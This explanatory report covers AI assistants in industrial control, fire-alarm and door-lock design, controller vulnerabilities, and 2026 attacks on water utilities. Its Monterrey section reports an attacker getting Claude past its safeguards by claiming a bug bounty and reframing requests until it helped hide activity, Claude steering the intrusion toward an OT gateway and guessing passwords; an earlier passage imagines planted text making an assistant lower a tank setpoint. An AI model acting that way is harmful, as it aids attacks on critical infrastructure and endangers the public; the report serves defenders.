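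At the time of the demonstration, Gemini could in effect control the windows directly. Google's confirmation step changed this for sensitive actions, which Gemini now proposes and a person approves. Similarly, in Kersting and Benndorf's prototype, an engineer has to confirm new code before it goes to the PLC. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, by Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, describes a simulated reactor network in which one agent inspects the network with read-only access, and people take part in decisions that would affect how the system behaves.

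Where an assistant writes setpoints directly, limiting how fast they can change gives staff more time to catch a harmful change. Suppose that planted text makes the assistant lower the tank's setpoint repeatedly, each time by an amount within the permitted range. If fixed code allows no more than 5 cm of change an hour, lowering the setpoint by 40 cm takes eight hours, so staff have a whole shift to notice. The limit doesn't protect against a stuck sensor, which gives a wrong reading even when the setpoint is right.

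### What human approval can catch

Official guidance also relies on human oversight, but approval works only if the person can spot a bad proposal. An assistant that is usually right can be hard to supervise, because months of good proposals may make the operator less careful. Suppose, as an invented example, an assistant proposes 50 changes a day and one of them is wrong. An operator who catches 95% of the wrong changes lets one through about every 20 days. If that figure falls to 50%, a wrong change gets through about every two days.

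When an attacker is involved, the operator is least likely to catch the bad proposals that matter most. A random mistake may look odd, but an attacker can inject a proposal with a reason written to persuade the operator.

The evidence for over-reliance in control rooms like these is mostly indirect. Google let its cooling AI act by itself after operators found its advice too much work to follow, which suggests that other owners will be tempted to drop the approval step. The operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that staff may defer to a system even when they have authority over it. Neither case involved a language model, and nobody counted how many bad actions people approved. Kersting and Benndorf note that evaluations of conversational assistants for engineers don't yet measure cognitive load.

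*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes alarm floods, in which many alarms go off in quick succession and can overwhelm operators. These floods are one of the main arguments for giving operators an AI assistant, but they also mean that the assistant's requests for approval will arrive when operators have the least time to examine them. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues call human operators essential and, in the same passage, describe them as constrained by scale, limited visibility and cognitive load.

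If fixed rules first rejected plainly unsuitable proposals, operators would have fewer to judge. How well they judge the rest also depends on what the approval screen shows. With the stuck sensor, a screen that shows only the assistant's explanation repeats the false level. If it also shows the readings of the two flow meters, an operator has a fair chance of noticing the contradiction.

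## Fire alarm panels and door controllers in an occupied building

A fire alarm system has to act without waiting for human approval. Within seconds of a detector's signal, it may sound the alarm, stop fans, bring the lifts down and unlock doors while hundreds of people are still inside. Those doors are also part of a physical access control system, which uses readers, controllers and locks to restrict who can open them. The same lock often has to let people escape a fire and keep strangers out.

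### One alarm, step by step

Suppose that a cable overheats in a storeroom on the fourth floor of an office building. The smoke detector on the ceiling is probably photoelectric. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Invisible Smoke*, a small lamp inside a dark chamber sends out pulses of light that normally miss the light sensor. Smoke scatters some of the light onto the sensor, which produces a current, and the detector raises an alarm when

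gain × current > threshold.

The signal goes to the fire alarm control panel, which typically follows a fixed table of causes and effects. The details depend on the building and the local code, but these responses are common:

| Equipment | Response to an alarm | If it responds without a fire | If it fails to respond to a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounders and flashing lights | Tell people to leave | Needless evacuation, and less trust in the next alarm | People stay, unaware of the fire |
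| Fans and dampers | Extract smoke, or stop the air and close the ducts | Poor ventilation for a while | Smoke spreads through the ducts |
| Lifts | Return to the exit floor and stay there | No lifts | People may ride to the burning floor |
| Electrically locked doors | Unlock | Strangers can walk in | People may be locked in |
| Gas suppression | Floods one room after a warning | Gas may injure anyone inside | The fire grows |

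An older version of NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, requires exit doors that the alarm unlocks to release before the sounders start or at the same moment (reproduced by the door-hardware website iDigHardware, 2010). Otherwise the first people to reach an exit might find it locked.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks because it needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. iDigHardware's *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012) points out that both terms usually describe whether the door is locked from the outside. Most fail-secure locks still let anyone inside leave by turning a handle or pushing a bar.

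A magnetic lock uses an electromagnet on the frame to hold a steel plate on the door. It always fails safe, because the magnet needs power to hold. But an ordinary handle doesn't release it, so the door needs a switch in its hardware, or a sensor and a push button, to let people out.

When a fire alarm unlocks a stairway door, the door stays latched, so it remains shut against the fire until somebody turns the handle. Under the 2024 model codes used in much of the US, stairway doors must unlock from the stair side on a fire alarm, a power failure or a signal from the fire command centre, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026). A designer of a multi-tenant office building objected on the site that this would give people from one company access to another's floor, and iDigHardware agreed that it would.

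### False alarms open doors and missed alarms keep them shut

The alarm's design determines how much of a building a false alarm unlocks. Calgary Fire Department's *Requirements for Electromagnetic Locks Installed for Security Purposes* (2023) requires a single-stage fire alarm to release every magnetic lock in the building. A two-stage alarm needs to release only the locks in the zones in alarm and along the way out.

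Intruders have exploited this without any computer skills. iDigHardware's *Mag locks security impact* (2012) describes a 2012 case in Dallas in which police believed a woman had pulled a fire alarm at a restaurant and then walked into a nearby television studio. The station had to broadcast its evening news from another building because nobody could turn the alarm off in time.

The theft of seven paintings from the Kunsthal museum in Rotterdam that October is less clear-cut. According to DutchNews' *Kunsthal security doors were not fully bolted on evening of theft* (2012), the museum said its electronic lock had switched off after an alarm, in line with fire regulations. CBS News' *Thieves gamed security system in Rotterdam art heist* reported that the thieves waited for the lock to release, broke the remaining mechanical lock and were gone in under two minutes. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Art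 heist museum says system in order* quotes a museum statement that the burglar alarm triggered the release. iDigHardware knew of no reason for a burglar alarm to unlock a door. If the museum's statement is right, a fire safety measure released the electronic lock in response to a break-in.

The opposite failure, in which doors stay locked during an emergency, is more dangerous. According to a reader of the same website, Calgary's fire department reported six emergencies in 2022 in which magnetic locks did not release properly. Most of those doors reportedly worked through the access control system, and some had failed touchless switches. This account is second-hand, but the department also complains in its own bulletin about installers who lacked knowledge or permits.

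A detector can also miss smoke because somebody has interfered with it. In laboratory tests on seven commercial smoke detectors, Liu and colleagues used electromagnetic interference from more than 3 metres away to cause false alarms or suppress real ones. They attacked one detector at a time, so in the storeroom fire a second detector down the corridor should still respond, though later.

The codes are written to balance the two risks. The 2024 model codes let some lift-lobby doors stay locked when someone pulls a manual alarm, presumably because anyone could pull it to get in, but the doors must unlock on an automatic alarm. Fire alarms during school shootings can draw people out into danger. According to a bulletin described in iDigHardware's *Follow up locked stairwell doors* (2023), some schools may keep everyone in place for up to three minutes while a trained official investigates an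 unplanned alarm. They must then evacuate unless somebody has verified that a shooter is on the property.

The conflict is avoidable on many doors. Calgary's bulletin suggests fail-secure electric strikes, which keep the outside locked without power while a push bar still opens the door from inside. With these strikes, a false alarm doesn't let anyone in, and people can still get out if the system misses a fire. This doesn't work for stairway doors that must let people back in, or for hospital wards that lock patients in for their own safety.

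### Suppression gas

Some server rooms and archives use gas to put out fires, because water would ruin their contents. An inert gas works by diluting the oxygen, which makes up about 20.9% of air. If the added gas makes up 40% of the room's atmosphere, the oxygen falls to

0.6 × 20.9 = 12.5%.

Most flames go out at that level. A healthy adult can usually still leave but shouldn't stay. Carbon dioxide is much more dangerous, because a concentration high enough to put out a fire is itself poisonous.

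Designers therefore often require two detectors to agree, followed by a warning and a countdown that a person can stop. Suppose that each detector gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and that these alarms are independent. They will overlap about

2 × 1 × 1 × (10 ÷ 525,600) = 0.00004

times a year, or once in 26,000 years. But steam from one broken pipe could set off both detectors, and an intruder in control of the panel might not need either. A hand-operated valve that blocks the gas pipe while people work in the room protects them in both cases.

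### Weaknesses in panels and door controllers

On May 29, 2025, CISA warned of two flaws in a fire panel from the Swedish company Consilium Safety, which has customers worldwide in sectors such as healthcare, energy and transport. According to CISA's *Consilium Safety CS5000 Fire Panel*, the panel had a default account with extensive permissions, and the account was unchanged on every installed system observed. The panel also had a built-in password that owners could not change. An attacker could operate the panel and possibly disable it. CISA rated both flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and Consilium planned no fix.

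In December 2025, CISA announced a software version that fixes both flaws. It also lowered the severity score to 8.4 and said the flaws are "not exploitable remotely", though the same notice still describes the fixed password as a way to gain remote access. Both statements may be true if an attacker first needs access to the panel's local network, but the lower score offers owners little reassurance. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

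Door controllers have more known problems. CISA's 2022 advisory *Carrier LenelS2 HID Mercury access panels* gave the maximum severity score of 10.0 to flaws that could let an attacker change a panel's relays. Trellix, the security company that found the flaws, said attackers could operate door locks remotely and that more than 20 vendors used boards from the same maker.

In August 2025, CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2* described flaws that could let an attacker alter a door controller's firmware and enter the space it protects. The manufacturer had already fixed or reduced most of them in a 2024 version. One of the controller's boards reads badges, exit buttons and fire alarm signals, and operates the relays that unlock doors. CISA warned about unauthorized entry, but an attacker who can change how the controller works might also be able to stop a door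 from releasing, which would matter most where the fire signal reaches the lock only through the controller.

In *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, Stockenreitner and Schober of the security company SEC Consult report more than 20 flaws in an access control system from dormakaba, whose customers include energy providers and airport operators. They could open any door connected to their test system. Most of the serious attacks needed access to the building's network, but the researchers also found a few dozen controllers reachable directly from the internet. Dormakaba worked with them for 18 months to fix the flaws, though some fixes require manual steps by the owner.

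### The 2021 lockout in Germany

None of those advisories describes an actual attack on a building, but attackers hit an office building's automation system in 2021. A German engineering firm had built and managed the system using KNX, a European standard for connecting devices such as lights and shutters. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), the firm suddenly lost contact with hundreds of devices. Attackers had wiped three quarters of the devices and locked them with a password feature meant to prevent tampering.

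According to investigators from the company Limes Security, the engineering firm lost access in the attack, though HSToday reported that the owners were locked out. For several weeks, staff had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. The investigators eventually recovered the password. Because the attackers had used it on every device, the firm then had the system working again within 30 minutes.

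The attackers left no ransom note and the devices kept no logs, so their motive and identity remain unknown. A second European firm soon reported a similar attack, which it believed came through a temporary network gateway that builders had installed and forgotten to remove.

Nobody reported that these attacks affected locks or fire alarms, and there is no sign that the attackers used AI. The precautions are simple. CISA passes on the KNX Association's advice to set the device password on every project and give it to the building's owner. Eberstaller, one of the investigators, adds in his talk *House of Br1cks* that the systems should never connect directly to the internet, and notes that electricians, not IT specialists, set them up.

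### Cameras that look for fire

Smoke takes time to reach a ceiling detector, especially in a large hall, whereas a camera can detect a flame across the room. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* and several other recent studies measure how well software detects flames in camera images.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two small neural networks to detect 95% of fires in a collection of still images. They detected over 99% of the images that showed both flames and smoke, but only 91 to 92% of those that showed smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. The networks gave some of the missed images a score of zero, so no alarm threshold could have caught them. The false alarms came from fog, clouds and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

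*Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (2026) reports that another detector missed a quarter of the smoke in its test images. Adding a step that checks video improved the results. The detector took 20 milliseconds to process a frame, but the time from ignition to alarm also depends on how long the fire takes to become visible and how long the software waits for confirmation.

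Checking whether a suspected fire persists over time can greatly reduce false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), this check cut false alarms on video from 52% to 4% of harmless clips, and with it the program detected 23 of 24 fires. Filters on single images cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless images, but they also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6%.

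These are small numbers. With 24 fires, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%. The published percentages fit about 25 harmless clips, so the 4% is probably a single clip. If a building had 100 cameras, and each recorded one scene a day as confusing as those clips, the system would raise

100 × 0.04 = 4

false alarms a day. An owner might accept that if each alarm only brings up a picture for a guard, but not if it empties the building.

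### Combining a camera with other sensors

In *MmodalFire*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded test fires simultaneously with a camera and with smoke, heat and radiation sensors. They burned materials specified in detector standards, using small rooms in two laboratories. They also made mist with dry ice and a humidifier, and found the humidifier's mist hard to tell from smoke by eye.

| Source | Smoke sensor | Temperature | Flame radiation |
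|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Rises | Hardly changes | Low |
| Cotton rope | Rises slowly | Hardly changes | Low |
| Polyurethane foam | Rises sharply | Rises quickly | High |
| n-Heptane, a liquid fuel | Hardly changes | Rises slowly | High |
| Dry ice or water mist | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

No single column identifies all four fires. An alarm that sounds when either smoke or radiation is high should catch them all and ignore the mist. If it required both, to avoid false alarms, it would catch only the foam fire. A learned program can weigh the readings less crudely, but it must still handle conflicting readings. The camera adds early warning of a visible fire, and the other sensors keep working when something blocks its view. *A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* notes that switching to infrared at night makes cameras less reliable.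 Dust and steam can set off conventional detectors.

### Which detectors may act alone

Fire codes depend on tested products, whether or not those products contain AI. NFPA 72 accepts video detection if a testing laboratory has listed the equipment for that purpose. EN 54, the European family of standards for fire alarm equipment, sets separate tests for different kinds of detector, including multi-sensor detectors that sense both smoke and heat. An approved multi-sensor detector can trigger the alarm by itself.

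Software without such approval can alert a guard or show a picture, but it can't replace a required detector. The research programs above would have to pass the relevant tests first. Approval also suits a fixed product better than one that retrains daily, as the cooling controller BCOOLER did. The EU's AI Act may impose further duties on the supplier.

### Face recognition at the door

Face recognition makes two kinds of error: it can reject an employee or accept a stranger. The risk of accepting a stranger depends on how many stored faces the system searches. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, the chance of at least one among N stored faces is

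1 − (1 − f)^N, or about N × f when this is small.

Suppose a face recognition system at a door has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison. In a company with 2,000 employees, a stranger who walks up to the camera has about a 2% chance of a match. If people must also present a badge, the system compares the face with only one stored image, and the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. False rejections are a more common problem. If the system wrongly rejects 1% of 4,000 entries a day, it stops 40 people, and colleagues may start holding the door open for them.

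These rates assume strangers who aren't trying to deceive the camera, so they don't apply to somebody with a photograph or a mask. Testers need to measure separately how many fakes the system accepts. Suppose that a check for a live face stops 99% of printed photographs, and that each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, so the system should block further attempts after repeated failures. Altered images are also a risk at enrolment, because a picture that blends two faces may match both people. This is a good reason to take the stored photograph in person.

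A door reader can also be a weak point. Stockenreitner and Schober found that companies often add a biometric reader as an extra check, mount it on the unsecured side of the door and connect it to the internal network. An intruder may then be able to use the reader to get onto the network that controls the locks. Face recognition should control only the way in, because people leaving a smoke-filled corridor can't be expected to look into a camera.

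### One network and one platform

Owners have practical reasons to manage this equipment together. SDM's *Johnson Controls Launches Web-Based Fire Alarm Management Workstation* (2025) describes a single workstation for managing fire alarms across campuses and large facilities. In August 2026, INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-27875* (2026) recorded a medium-severity flaw in earlier versions of the workstation, which kept sensitive data readable in memory. HSToday notes that many building management systems also connect to security and alarm systems.

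Systems that share a network are more likely to fail together. Stockenreitner and Schober found controllers for public and restricted areas on the same network, without adequate separation, in almost all the access control installations they had seen. If the fire panel is on that network too, one intruder may be able to silence the alarm and keep doors locked at the same time.

An AI platform that coordinates the equipment can also make a bad decision without any intruder. A learned ventilation controller might treat a fire as a warm room and increase the airflow, which would spread the smoke. The fire panel therefore needs fixed logic that overrides the controller.

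For doors, the usual logic is

unlock = fire alarm OR power failure OR manual release.

An owner tired of false alarms may want the AI to check the cameras before the doors unlock. If 1,000 buildings each have one false alarm a month and one fire every 20 years, together they have 12,000 false alarms and 50 fires a year. If the AI misses 8% of fires, about the rate for smoke-only images, it will keep doors locked in four fires a year, no matter how many false alarms it stops. The doors would still open if the power failed or someone found and used the manual release, but people would have to wait until then.

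Letting the AI unlock doors as an additional trigger avoids that danger, but four false alarms a day would open the secured doors four times a day. It would be better for the AI to show a guard the camera picture while the approved detectors control the doors. Where the code allows a delay for checking, the delay should end automatically, like the three-minute delay in the school bulletin.

Most of the platform's useful functions would still work if the fire panel sent it information but accepted no commands from it. Staff would have to walk to the panel to silence or reset an alarm. Calgary already requires a manual test of every magnetic lock at least once a year, including whether it releases on alarm. Running that test with the platform disconnected would show whether the doors still open without it.

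## The AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, 2026

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's language model Claude to explore it. The intruder had not asked about the utility's operational technology (OT), but Claude identified a server that linked the office network to it and then tried to log in to that server. The attempts failed, and investigators found no sign that anyone reached the control systems.

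Two security companies supplied most of the evidence. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which had analysed the Triton malware, to examine those that concerned the utility. Dragos published a summary of the findings, *AI in the Breach*, in May 2026.

### The wider campaign

The utility was one victim in a campaign against Mexican government bodies. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), a separate study of files from one of the attacker's servers, dates the first activity to December 27, 2025, and the campaign ran until mid-February. Gambit counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 organisations plus the utility. Oasis describes a single attacker, but Live Science describes a small group.

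According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

Some of the bodies Gambit named dispute its account. The state of Jalisco denied a breach, and the national electoral institute said it had found none in recent months. The tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But the attacker had asked Claude for help deleting logs, so a clean log is weak evidence that no breach happened. Oasis Security also found extracts from government databases on the server, so at least some of the breaches probably happened. Monterrey's utility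 did not immediately comment.

Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the next steps, wrote scripts, and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned the stolen material into structured reports in Spanish. According to *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems*, from Cyber Security News, AI directed roughly 75% of the remote commands in the wider campaign. This figure doesn't measure how much of the skilled work the AI did, because one script can issue hundreds of commands.

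### From the office network to the gateway

The intruder probably entered the utility's network through a vulnerable web server or with stolen credentials and then told Claude to survey the internal machines. Claude found one with an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and office computers, and a SCADA management platform that staff could open in a web browser.

Utilities install such gateways so that, for example, a planner can check the water tank's level from a desk instead of phoning the control room. But the gateway has to be reachable from the office and connected to the OT, so it gives an intruder in the office network a possible way into the OT. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders got in through a badly configured firewall.

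SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude judged the platform valuable because of its importance to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Claude noticed that the login page asked only for a password, read the vendor's documentation, and assembled lists of likely passwords. Two automated rounds of guesses failed, and the intruder then went back to stealing data from other systems.

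Even after logging in, the intruder might not have been able to control a pump. Owners can set up some gateways only to send readings out, while others also accept commands. With a read-only gateway, the intruder could have watched the tank's level and learned how the process behaves. If the gateway accepted commands, the intruder might also have changed the setpoint, and the PLC would have followed it. Because the password guesses failed, the recovered files can't show how much access a login would have given.

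### What the recovered files can show

Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI, along with logs of the attacker's exchanges with the models. Investigators usually have to infer an intruder's intentions from traces on the victim's machines, but here they could read the requests and replies in order. The logs are strong evidence that the gateway first came up in a reply from Claude.

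The most striking file is a script of about 17,000 lines that Claude wrote and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules do jobs such as collecting passwords, searching databases and moving between machines, all using publicly known techniques. The script's length is not very impressive in itself, because a language model can easily produce thousands of lines, and many may be unnecessary.

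The files show less about the attacker's own skill. They record only what the attacker typed, and someone who knew something about OT might not have needed to mention it. The attacker also had some ability without AI, since Gambit found that they compromised several victims manually (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The attacker left conversations with Claude where anyone could find them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar carelessness in a related intrusion in April 2026, in which the attackers repeatedly failed to copy password data and kept correcting their scripts. Unit 42 interprets this trial and error as a sign that they used a language model. That is plausible, because a server used in the campaign hosted a chat interface for such models, but people also fix scripts by trial and error.

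This evidence suggests the attacker could get into poorly defended networks but was bad at covering their tracks. Evidence on AI-assisted intrusions probably over-represents such attackers, because more careful attackers don't leave their chat logs in public.

### Faster use of known techniques

The case is good evidence that AI sped up familiar methods. Dragos estimates that Claude cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. Claude also identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network.

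This could matter a great deal to a defender. Suppose that a utility's staff review their network logs once a week. If an intruder needs ten days to find the gateway, at least one review will take place in that time. If the intruder starts at a random moment and needs five hours, the chance of a review in that time is only

5 ÷ 168 = 3%.

The size of the speed-up is less certain, because nobody ran the same intrusion without AI for comparison. Dragos based its estimate on its analysts' experience. An expert who already had tools would have saved less time than a beginner who had to write them.

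### Knowledge of OT

It is harder to judge whether AI supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. Dragos writes in its blog post that the attacker "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of OT, and the files support this. The page that offers the full report makes a stronger claim: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." That may well be true, but the attacker may have had knowledge that the files don't show.

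Claude's contribution was also fairly narrow. It identified an industrial product, worked out why a water utility's gateway might be valuable, and found the manual. An attacker who had noticed the product's name could have learned much of this from a web search. Nothing in the case required knowledge of how Monterrey's pumps and reservoirs work together, or of which change would do damage.

Even so, pointing out the gateway may be enough to increase the danger. Dragos argues that far more attackers specialise in IT than in OT, and that AI can direct the IT specialists towards industrial targets. With invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, and that 50 of them would look for OT without help. If AI points out a gateway to the other 950 and one in five of them tries it, the number of attempts rises from 50 to

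50 + 190 = 240.

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the expected number of successes rises from one every two years to more than two a year, even though none of the attackers has become better at operational technology (OT).

Outside experts disagree about how much to conclude from this intrusion. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised OT knowledge. That is an overstatement for attackers who want to damage a plant, since this one didn't get past a login page. WaterISAC's more measured *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" but warns that they make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

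### Whether AI could have caused physical harm

The case provides almost no evidence that AI could have disrupted the water supply. SecurityWeek reports that the intruder never even gained a view of the industrial systems. A promotional page from Dragos nevertheless calls the case the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", which is true only if a failed login counts as an attack.

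To cause harm, the intruder would have had to get through the gateway, find a command that the equipment accepted, and choose one that the remaining safeguards didn't block. In the tank, a separate float switch would still have closed the inlet. Dragos assesses that current AI models don't give attackers new OT-specific capabilities.

Dragos' *ZionSiphon* describes a cruder attempt at physical disruption. ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, and Dragos concluded that its author used a language model to write it. The code was broken and showed little or no knowledge of desalination or industrial protocols, so Dragos expected it to have no significant effect on a plant.

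Neither failure sets a limit on what AI can do. The Monterrey intruder gave up after two rounds of guesses, so Claude never had to deal with an industrial process. In later laboratory tests, Claude helped exploit flaws in industrial controllers (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Attackers also don't need AI to threaten water supplies. Groups linked to Iran are suspected of carrying out the 2026 campaign against US water systems (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*). Nobody has identified the Monterrey attacker, whose consistent use of Spanish is the only published clue.

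### The responses of Anthropic and OpenAI

The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay people to find flaws in their systems. When the attacker also asked for help hiding the activity, Claude objected, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The attacker kept changing the approach until Claude complied, though it still refused some later requests.

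Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It said it uses examples of misuse to improve Claude, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had probes that could disrupt misuse. The company did not dispute that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards.

In February, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies, according to Claims Journal. But after Dragos' report, it told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. These statements could both be true if ChatGPT refused requests for hacking advice while GPT-4.1 summarised the files. OpenAI called such analysis "inherently dual use", because defenders do it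 too. It has a point, since a model often can't determine whether a thief or an investigator sent it a batch of documents. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts.

The activity continued after the bans. Unit 42 found that related infrastructure was still in use in June 2026, and that the targets included municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers ran their own chat interface, which can connect to several companies' models, so losing access to one model may not have stopped them for long.

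### What stopped the intrusion

The login page stopped the intruder from getting further into the utility's OT. Dragos' summary gives no reason why the password guesses failed and mentions no alarm or intervention by staff. The simplest explanation is that the correct password wasn't on Claude's lists.

If so, an ordinary precaution made the difference. An attacker who tries likely passwords will quickly guess a vendor's default password. A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits is one of 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. At ten guesses a second, trying half of them would take about 4,500 years. AI can improve the guesses when a person has picked a predictable password, but not when the password is random.

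The intruder's lack of interest in OT also helped. Someone determined to reach the pumps could have looked for the password in staff files or tried another route, and a single password offers little protection against such an intruder. A second login factor would have made a stolen password less useful, and proper network separation would have kept most office computers from reaching the login page.

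Dragos concludes that prevention alone is becoming inadequate and that utilities also need to monitor traffic inside their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and prevention worked in this case, but the advice is still sensible. Hundreds of failed logins on one page are easy to detect, and an alarm could have alerted staff to an intruder who was already inside the office network.

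## Attacks on internet-exposed controllers in 2026

In July 2026 attackers reached water utilities' controllers in the US directly over the internet, whereas the Monterrey intruder had to cross an office network before finding a login page for the control systems. In October somebody warmed the freezers of hundreds of French supermarkets in much the same way. Nobody has published evidence that AI played a part in either attack. US agencies report AI-written tools aimed at Siemens controllers, but no damage from them so far.

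### The US water campaign

On July 28, Minnesota's IT agency reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 of the state's water systems, according to the security company Forescout. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) describes how attackers in Braham disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant. In Plymouth, they hit two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. No city reported a decline in water quality.

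Two days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees US drinking water, reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that at least seven states were affected. By August 4, ABC News had reported at least 12, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. Besides Minnesota, they included Georgia, Michigan and South Dakota. The attackers hit nine systems in Michigan and one sewage pumping station in South Dakota. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, though some of these may not have lost control of anything.

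The attackers connected to two models of small PLC from Rockwell Automation, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords on them. After such a change, the control centre keeps polling the old address and gets no reply, and the password locks staff out even after they find the new address. The PLC can still run its local loop, but nobody in the control centre can see the water level or change the setpoint.

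The effects varied widely. According to the FBI and EPA, the outcome depended on the model of PLC, whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether the utility could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. That is more serious than a changed address, because staff can no longer trust the local control loop either.

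Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Pressure normally pushes water out through leaks in a pipe, but when it drops, untreated groundwater can seep in, so utilities commonly tell customers to boil their water after a loss of pressure, even when nobody has tampered with the treatment process.

The notice says the attackers were "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests some of the controllers had none. The 2021 attack on the German office building worked similarly.

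### An uncertain link to Iran

Many people immediately suspected Iran. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) notes that the attacks came during the Iran war. On July 22, CISA had also expanded an advisory about Iranian-affiliated attacks on PLCs to cover Siemens and Schneider Electric devices as well as Rockwell's. VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* reports that US agencies tied that earlier activity to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Those attackers apparently used no undisclosed flaws and could use Rockwell's own engineering software.

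Forescout sees similarities in technique and equipment but no confirmed link. The similarities are fairly weak evidence, because almost anyone with ordinary software can use the technique on an exposed device, and CISA had already described it publicly. The timing and choice of targets fit Iran, but in the published record its involvement remains a suspicion.

### Why anyone could reach the controllers

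Water towers and pumping stations are often miles from the nearest office, and a mobile modem is a cheap way to connect them. If the modem has a public internet address and forwards traffic to the PLC behind it, anyone on the internet can send the PLC messages. Many PLCs don't check who sent a command. Search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices make exposed PLCs easy to find.

On August 3, Forescout used one of these search engines to count Rockwell controllers. Censys, which runs another, had earlier counted more.

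| Count | Controllers | Worldwide | In the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, earlier scan | All Rockwell models found | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| Forescout, August 3 | All Rockwell models found | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| Forescout, August 3 | MicroLogix 1400 | 2,224 | 1,706 |
| Forescout, August 3 | MicroLogix 1100 | 349 | 168 |

The difference between the two totals doesn't mean that 800 owners disconnected their controllers, since the two companies may count differently. Forescout's historical series is a better guide. It fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, or by about

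(7,814 − 4,169) ÷ 75 = 49 controllers a month.

At that rate, the rest would take another seven years to disappear. The August figure was actually a little above June's.

More than 70% of the exposed US controllers were on mobile networks. Forescout found 22 in cities that the campaign had hit, though it couldn't confirm that the attackers had accessed those devices. Fifteen of them had neighbouring network addresses, similar serial numbers and largely the same software, so one organisation probably installed all fifteen. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside contractors. If one such setup is vulnerable, the contractor's other customers probably are too.

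Old software flaws may not have mattered in these attacks, though they got much of the blame. Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers exploited any flaw, and the reported effects didn't require one. A fully patched controller with no password could have been just as easy to take over. Nineteen of the 22 controllers ran software with a flaw known since 2017, which can be exploited only if the owner has enabled a particular service. Rockwell discontinued the smaller model in 2022, so it will get no more patches.

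The same goes for AI. The FBI and EPA notice doesn't mention it, and the work was hardly beyond people. Suppose that it takes 15 minutes to reconfigure a controller by hand. A hundred of them would take

100 × 15 ÷ 60 = 25 hours,

which is about a day's work for three people. An ordinary script could do it faster still. AI might have helped to write such a script, but the campaign would have been quite possible without it.

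### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

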